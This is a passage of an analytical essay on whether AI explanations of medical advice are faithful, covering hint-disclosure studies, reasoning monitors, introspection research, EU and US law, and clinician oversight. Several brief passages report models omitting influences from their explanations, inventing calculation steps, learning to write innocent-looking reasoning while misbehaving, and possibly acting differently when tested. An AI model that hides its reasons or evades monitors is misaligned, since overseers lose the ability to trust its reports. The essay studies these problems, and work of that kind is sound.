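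Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. But an explanation can be incomplete and still be accurate about what it includes. A physician who names the two facts that decided a case has told the truth, even though those facts don't fully describe how the physician reached the decision.

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) answer the critics by pointing out that physicians' explanations also often fail to match their reasoning, yet we rely on them anyway. They argue that an approximate explanation can still help a physician predict how the system's answer would change if, for example, the patient were older or had a different test result. They also cite a study in which heat maps helped radiologists decide when to follow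 an AI system, though other studies have found that explanations made people rely on AI too much.

They concede that a false reason has limited uses. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, when the real motive is fear of losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but if the organization finds the money, the manager will still say no. A false but plausible explanation of an AI system's answer could mislead a physician about the next patient in the same way.

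A colleague can usually check a radiologist's stated finding against the film, but a heat map shows only which part of the film mattered to the AI system, not what the system found there. Holm notes that physicians are likely to assume it found whatever they themselves consider important in that area. They may then take the heat map as support for a finding that played no part in the system's answer. In one early study, post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

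Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. That seems right as long as someone else can still justify or test the decision.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats most AI that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as high-risk. Article 13 requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Neither article requires a complete causal explanation of each output.

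Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from whoever used the system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only to uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public health care. The list doesn't include ordinary diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. A patient could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86 if an emergency department sent them to the back of the line on a system's advice, but not if diagnostic software misread their scan.

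The Act originally set the high-risk rules to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices in December 2026.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to demanding a causal explanation. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. In a February 2025 ruling about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A plausible rationalization would not meet that standard. But the right generally doesn't apply when a physician considers an AI system's advice and then makes the decision.

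In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises physicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that physicians can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition is part of the law itself. Software that analyzes medical images cannot qualify, even if it explains its recommendations well.

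Software that fails the condition can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the company may have to submit evidence that it is safe and works. Under American law, then, an explanation that physicians can check can replace FDA review for some products, and companies can sell black boxes that pass the review.

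## Can AI systems report their own reasoning better than physicians do?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Physicians' explanations are often unfaithful, and so are those of language models, which regularly leave out things that changed their answers. But a researcher who doubts an AI's explanation can test it by giving the AI the same case again with one fact changed. This is harder to do with a physician, who would remember the patient.

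### Four kinds of account

One kind of report is a heat map of an X-ray, in which a program estimates how much each patch of the film affected a network's answer. No physician could draw such a map reliably. The breast specialists who glimpsed a mammogram, for example, could often sense an abnormality without being able to locate it.

A language model can also write a rationale after it has answered. This is the closest equivalent to asking a physician to explain a judgment, and in both cases the explanation may not match the reasoning that led to the conclusion.

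Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to writing out the steps of a hard math problem. A model can compute only so far in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back before the next. The Swedish doctors who thought aloud about cholesterol drugs could presumably have made the same decisions in silence, but a model may be unable to solve a long problem without writing, in which case the text contains part of the computation.

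Researchers can also study the network directly by recording the numbers inside it while it works and changing some of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal pattern that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers can't replace one idea with another in a physician's mind to see whether the diagnosis changes.

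### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of the explanations, the rate is 25 percent.

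Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in 2023. They gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first, and the models then leaned toward the first option on new questions, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the models' explanations never mentioned such influences. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise favored the stockings on the right without mentioning the stockings' position.

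Those models predate the ones that developers now train to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models with six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed what changed its answer.

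Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Three methods of judging whether a text acknowledged a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so small differences between studies may reflect only the method used.

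A larger gap separated the reasoning from the final answer, which is the part that most people read. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that models recognize the influence of a hint and then suppress it. Part of the gap may instead arise because final answers are often short summaries and because keywords cannot reliably distinguish relying on a hint from merely noticing it.

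### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Samples in which the answer was always B no longer misled the models much, and they wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time. But when the researchers added a one-sentence hint that a wrong option was correct, the models picked it 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 percent of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

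Someone who types a false hint into a chatbot knows it is there, but a physician may not realize that an AI has picked up a wrong diagnosis from a patient's record. Hospital staff can copy such an error from one note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested two simplified versions of this problem. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible answer mentioned the added sentence.

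| Model | Added sentence | Chose the wrong option | Answer did not mention the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Made-up evidence | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Made-up evidence | 43% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Made-up evidence | 21% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% |

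The bare assertion misled every model more often than the made-up evidence did, and the models mentioned it less. When an answer did not mention the made-up evidence, the model had chosen the wrong option only 2 to 15 percent of the time, but when an answer did not mention the bare assertion, the model had followed it 61 to 88 percent of the time. A physician who sees only the answer therefore cannot tell from the omission whether the model was misled.

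The reasoning texts mentioned the added sentence much more often. The two models that reveal theirs left it out of only 2 to 19 percent. Linzmayer and Elhadad then used a weaker AI model as a monitor, which read either the reasoning or the answer and flagged decisions that something other than the clinical evidence had steered. With false alarms allowed on 5 percent of clean cases, the monitor caught 78 percent of the steered decisions when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32 percent when it read any model's final answer. The 78 percent is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. With only general instructions, it caught 46 percent. The companies behind the most capable models withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that uses one may have only the answer to check.

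None of these studies gave physicians the same test. The closest equivalent is the bronchiolitis experiment, in which a few words of history changed which features radiologists reported. But it measured what they saw on the film, not whether they would have admitted that the history influenced them. So these results don't show whether a physician would disclose a hint more often than Claude does.

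### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A model's written reasoning could mention every relevant fact and still have no effect on its answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested for this by changing one clinical detail in a question and running it again. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, an average of 72.9 percent of such changes neither altered the answer nor appeared in the reasoning.

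The unchanged answers were rarely mistakes. Two physicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. But reasoning based on the question should at least have reflected the new detail. The models also did about as well when Xu and colleagues corrupted their reasoning partway through or asked them to answer without any, so they evidently didn't need it for these questions. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may rely more on the reasoning they write.

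Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10 percent of the deletions changed the answer. The other quotations may still have been real reasons for the answer, because evidence can be redundant. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical electrocardiogram and a blood test that shows heart damage, a physician would still diagnose a heart attack if any one of the three were missing.

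Deletions lowered the models' overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper also reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. The models had answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly before the deletions, so there were far fewer wrong answers to fix than right answers to spoil.

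Reasoning text is better evidence when a model can't solve the problem without it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task required written reasoning. It describes most leading models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Developers can easily make this evidence less reliable by penalizing a model for writing down bad reasoning, because the model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.

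New designs may also reduce how much a model needs to write. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model will make it reveal less of its "thinking". Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

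### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down. When Anthropic's researchers traced how it did this in 2025, they found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, with carrying the 1.

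The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. The schoolbook method it describes can justify the answer without having produced it, like the written working for 17 times 23. Some physicians' explanations, including the Plymouth doctors' statements about family history, may also have come from imitating other people's explanations.

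With Claude, the researchers could then examine how it had actually reached the answer. They also found cases where the steps it gave were made up. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its stated steps matched what was happening inside the model.

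This kind of inspection was far from practical for hospitals. It captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of tens of words, whereas a patient's medical record can run to many thousands of words.

### Models that can state their own preferences

Models may still be able to report something about how they decide, despite Claude's mistake about addition. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a study similar to the Plymouth one on two OpenAI models, but they set the weight of each feature themselves. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper without showing them the weights. Afterwards, they asked the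 models to make new choices for the shoppers and, separately, to state how heavily they were weighing each feature.

The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from the choices for GPT-4o, and 0.50 for a smaller version. Before the training, the models' statements had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with these inferred weights, so the models could not have guessed them. After the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences that nobody had trained into the models, the correlations also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

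The Plymouth doctors' correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 look similar to the models' 0.5, but the doctors had an easier test. Anyone with medical training could guess that cholesterol would matter more than personality, whereas nobody could guess that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The models' correlation may therefore be better evidence of self-knowledge than the doctors' higher one. The comparison is loose, because the Plymouth figure is an average over doctors while the models' figure combines all the shoppers, and buying a condo is not much like treating a patient. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. The training that gave the models their preferences may also have taught them to report those preferences correctly.

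*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on models whose inner workings the researchers could study. Partway through training, one model's choices matched its assigned weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After more practice at choosing, and none at reporting, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. For a while, then, the model had something like tacit knowledge, since it could use preferences that it could not report accurately. Smaller models in the same family did not get past that stage with the same training.

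Atkinson and colleagues then compared which parts of a model mattered when it chose and which mattered when it reported. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

A test like this might eventually show whether to believe an AI's account without anyone checking what it says. No comparable test exists for physicians. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on one version of the original model and all the inaccurate ones on an earlier version, so the scores may partly reflect other differences between those two versions.

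### Can a model observe its own states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct test called concept injection. Researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that received the pattern for text in capital letters and reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The models gave accurate reports like this only some of the time.

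Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may be detecting only that something is odd, not that someone has altered their internal state. They added trials in which the written prompt pushed a model toward a concept but nobody altered its internal state. In these trials, four models often reported an alteration.

Other results are mixed. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when researchers simply asked a model whether it noticed an injection, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favorable, concluding that models process information about their internal states before they answer. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models that learned to explain themselves from a fixed set of examples could track their own behavior even as it drifted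 from what the examples described.

For a hospital, the accuracy of a model's reports about medical decisions matters more than whether the model truly introspects. These experiments did not test how accurate such reports are.

### Running the same case again

This evidence gives no reason to trust an AI's account of a medical decision more than a physician's. But there is a better way to find out what drives an AI's advice than relying on its account.

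One decision by a doctor doesn't show which of the patient's risk factors affected it. But if an AI recommends a cholesterol drug, a physician can delete the family history and resubmit the case to a copy with no memory of the first attempt. Some models vary their answers at random, so the physician should run both versions of the case several times. If the advice reliably changes, the family history mattered for this patient, even if the AI's explanation omits or denies it.

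Deleting one fact at a time can miss a cause. If high cholesterol and diabetes are each enough for the AI to recommend the drug, removing either one doesn't change the recommendation, so the physician has to remove both. The number of combinations doubles with each cue that can be present or absent, so thirteen such cues give 8,192 different patients. Each Plymouth doctor rated 130. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the models run locally on eight graphics processors took about 50 hours to produce well over half of the roughly 364,000 answers. At that rate, a similar small model could assess all 8,192 patients in less than two hours.

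Test results for one copy of an AI model also hold for every identical copy used in the same way. By testing one of the two rheumatologists who shared a department, researchers would have learned little about the other. A hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model, but it could reuse the same cases.

Rerunning a case reveals only the effects of facts that somebody thinks to change, so it could easily miss a network's reliance on a scanner's mark. A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Even with a perfect measurement showing that an AI gives almost no weight to family history, a physician would find it hard to tell whether the AI is making a mistake or has learned something that physicians have not.

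## Can a physician catch the errors of a more accurate AI?

A physician who is less accurate than an AI system can improve on its results only by being good at spotting its errors. How good the physician has to be depends on both the physician's accuracy and the system's.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

On written cases, AI systems now diagnose more accurately than the average physician working alone. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinicians that chooses questions and tests, then revises its diagnosis as results arrive. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it named the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them.

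These cases were highly unusual, and the study left out the specialists a hospital would normally bring in. On more typical emergency cases the gap was smaller, at 80 percent to 47 percent. Both sets of cases were simulated, so the results don't show what would have happened to patients.

AI also did better than physicians on 150 primary care cases in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026). The first diagnosis from a clinical system called Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for physicians. Four general-purpose models scored between 67 and 79 percent. Accepting the alternative diagnoses listed in the reference raised the physicians' score to 85 percent and Doctorina's to 97 percent, so many of the physicians' "wrong" answers were reasonable possibilities.

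Another *Science* study, from April 2026, included real patients already treated at a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model matched and often outperformed doctors. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones have since surpassed it.

Experienced physicians were more accurate than the best AI system in a study of skin lesions that Julien Anriot and colleagues published in June 2026. The study had 652 physicians sort lesions into nine categories, using a pool of 1,117 cases chosen to include rare and difficult ones. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives an average accuracy of 65.9 percent for all physicians and 74.2 percent for those with more than ten years' experience. The best AI system, a version of a model called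 PanDerm, scored 72.2 percent.

The experts' 2-point lead over the AI was small compared with the differences among the experts. *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (Smith, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.7 points in the experts' scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the experts scored below the AI's average.

The AI was better at the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malignant lesions it caught and the share of benign ones it cleared, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for physicians. It cleared 94 percent of benign lesions, so an average of 0.82 means it caught only about 70 percent of malignant ones. Expert dermatologists caught the largest share of malignant lesions. McNulty (2026) explains that clinicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer.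 A patient who fears a missed cancer more than an unnecessary biopsy might reasonably prefer the expert, even though the AI has the higher balanced accuracy.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 90 percent of the time and a physician 80 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the physician is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the AI is. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in 180 (0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000), and the physician would be right and the AI wrong in 80 (0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000). They would disagree in 260 cases, and the AI would be right in 69 percent of those.

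Accuracy falls to 80 percent if the physician always insists on their own answer and stays at 90 percent if the physician always defers to the AI. If the physician overrides the AI only some of the time, accuracy depends on the share of the AI's errors that the physician overrides (h, for helpful) and the share of its correct answers that the physician overrides (w, for wrongful), both counted only among the disagreements.

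| AI alone | AI errors overridden (h) | Correct AI answers overridden (w) | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 30% | 88.6% |
| 99% | 60% | 20% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 60% | 2% | 99.1% |

The physician in the second row catches half of the AI's errors and still makes the results worse. Catching 40 errors doesn't make up for spoiling 54 correct answers. If the AI's accuracy is a and the physician's is p, the general formula is

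accuracy together = a + h × p × (1 − a) − w × a × (1 − p)

Overriding helps only if

h ÷ w > [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the physician's. For the first AI that is 9 ÷ 4, so the physician must override its errors at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they override its correct answers. For an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio is 99 ÷ 4, or about 25. Such an AI would be wrong in 8 of its 206 disagreements with this physician.

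The ratio h ÷ w is a likelihood ratio, like the one used for a family doctor's gut feeling. It measures how strongly the physician's suspicion indicates that the AI has made a mistake. In the Norwegian study of cancer, doctors' suspicions had a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If a physician's suspicions about the AI were equally informative, they would be just good enough to improve on the 90 percent system and far from good enough to improve on the 99 percent one.

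Real errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors made by the 90 percent accurate AI are on cases that the physician also gets wrong. The physician can then catch at most 50 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 80, and the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 3.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If each caught error prevents ten times as much harm as each wrongful override causes, the required ratio falls from 25 to about 2.5. A doctor who insists on a second look at a child the AI classified as healthy can therefore reduce harm even while lowering overall accuracy. But this justifies overriding the AI only in the safer direction.

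### How physicians use advice that is usually right

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians who treat skin disease, whose decisions can be used to calculate these rates. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

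The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of the same decisions, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

In 48 decisions, the physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, and they kept their answer in 31 of them (65 percent). In another 171, they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and they failed to adopt its answer in 61 (36 percent). They were therefore 1.8 times as likely to reject CORA's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. To do as well in these decisions as they would have by always accepting CORA's answer, they needed a ratio of about 3.6 (171/48).

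The citations changed how readily physicians gave in:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | Failed to adopt CORA's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
| None supported CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

When no citation seemed to support CORA, physicians resisted nearly all of its errors, but they also rejected two thirds of its correct answers. They had become more skeptical of everything CORA told them, which does not mean they could identify its mistakes. When a citation did seem to support a wrong answer, most of them abandoned a correct answer of their own.

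CORA made few errors, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians also had no chance to learn CORA's weaknesses, since they saw only 16 questions and nobody told them which of its answers were right. With months of feedback, they might have done better. But they used a version of CORA that ran on a fairly weak model. A GPT-5 version answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly, which would leave a physician fewer errors to find.

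Other studies have found the same pattern. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In an earlier study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, while physicians using it had a median of 76 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the 2026 results with CORA suggest that the problem persists with better models.

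"Worse" here means worse than the AI alone. Physicians usually do better with AI than without it, but not always. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

Physicians can fail by trusting AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, appeared in 75 percent of the studies of algorithmic advice that epocrates describes, and was strongest among the most expert decision-makers. Warning physicians not to trust the AI may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

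### Do explanations help physicians find the errors?

A bad explanation from an AI might alert the physician to a bad answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations.

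The researchers also built systems with deliberate flaws, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These systems lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, but the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The flawed systems' heat maps highlighted parts of the film unrelated to the disease, yet clinicians mostly failed to recognize from this that the systems were flawed.

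Those explanations were crude by today's standards. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared heat maps, similar images and written explanations with a prediction alone. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the written explanations to justify a diagnosis that another system had already made, whether it was right or wrong.

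In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Seeing the AI's prediction without an explanation raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction with a written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The written explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, which produced a larger overall gain because the AI was usually right.

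In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin diseases from a photograph. Their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and AI raised that by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that explanations made physicians less accurate, but it also gives no sign that they helped.

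Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more, which fits this explanation. But the physicians were right about only one case in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose. The physicians who used CORA were right far more often to begin with, and when CORA disagreed with their correct answers, they gave up about a third of them.

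The written explanations gave physicians a better sense of when their own judgments were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful for oversight, because someone deciding whether to override an AI needs to know when their own judgment is reliable, but it did not lead to better diagnoses in this study.

Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), they increased clinicians' trust without improving their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reported an improvement in accuracy. An explanation that points to a feature the physician can check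 on the skin may work better than a heat map, but it cannot help when the physician confirms that the feature is there and doesn't know that it is misleading.

It may also matter whether physicians see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgment. Xu and colleagues tested both orders and counted participants as deferential if they got none of the cases right that the AI got wrong. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, but Xu and colleagues recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Disagreements would then at least be visible, which they may not be if a physician looks at the film with the AI's answer already in mind.

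### Errors a physician cannot see

Sometimes an AI relies on something in an image that no expert can perceive. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. On X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Differences in body size, disease and breast density did not explain this performance, and the networks could still identify race after the researchers had filtered the images until experts could no longer tell that they were X-rays.

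A network trained to detect disease might infer a patient's race from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut. For example, if hospitals had underdiagnosed Black patients in the records it learned from, it might miss more disease in them. The chest would look normal to a radiologist checking one of the missed cases, so a report calling it normal would not seem wrong.

Researchers have since learned part of what the networks detect. William Lotter found in 2024 that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence a network's predictions of race, and that correcting for them reduced a known tendency to underdiagnose some groups. That year Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, including Gichoya, reported that the networks that encoded the most demographic information tended to be the least fair. Developers could correct the unfairness at the hospital whose images they had trained on, but the correction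 often failed at other hospitals.

Researchers found these problems by comparing thousands of patients. Even a perfectly attentive physician could not have found them by reviewing one case at a time, because a single missed diagnosis does not show whether the system misses more diagnoses in one group than in another.

Human experts also respond to things they cannot point to, like the radiologists who sensed cancer in half a second. A colleague with similar training might get the same impression from the same film. But when a network responds to a pattern that no person perceives, the physician has no impression of their own to compare with the network's output.

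### What happens to the physician's own skill

To catch an AI's errors, a physician must keep some ability to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this ability at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after.

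Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the drop. They may have searched the screen less carefully once they were used to the AI doing it.

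The study doesn't prove this. It didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so those examined without it in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. The clinics also became much busier, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. A drop after three months could reflect a change in habits that would quickly reverse if the AI were switched off, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

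Later writers disagree about what follows from such a loss. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 *JAMA* article, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors expect it to widen AI's lead over physicians. The loss could equally be a reason to have physicians work without AI some of the time. If the physician's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while the AI's stays at 90, the ratio required for overriding rises from 2.25 to about 3.9, so the physician needs to be better at recognizing the AI's errors than before.

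Less skilled people may also be more inclined to defer. In Xu's study, the deferential members of the public had been right 65.8 percent of the time before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5 percent for the others. But the definition of "deferential" partly guarantees this result, because people with little skill will tend to get cases that are hard for the AI wrong even without deferring.

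### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Regulators commonly rely on a physician, the "clinician in the loop", to review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that build AI to the doctors who use it. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer.

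If the endocrinologist accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The doctor therefore has good reason to go along with the AI even when it is probably wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this oversight depends on a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can look after their patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

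According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a June 2026 *Lancet* article similarly concludes that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to a quick approval. An overseer who approves everything does not lower the AI's accuracy, but gives patients and regulators the false impression that someone is checking.

Some researchers want to fix this arrangement. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things clinicians need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. All four would help the endocrinologist. But the physicians who used CORA had the time and full authority to reject its answers, and they still rejected too many correct ones. Knowing where the system tends to fail might have helped them more than extra time.

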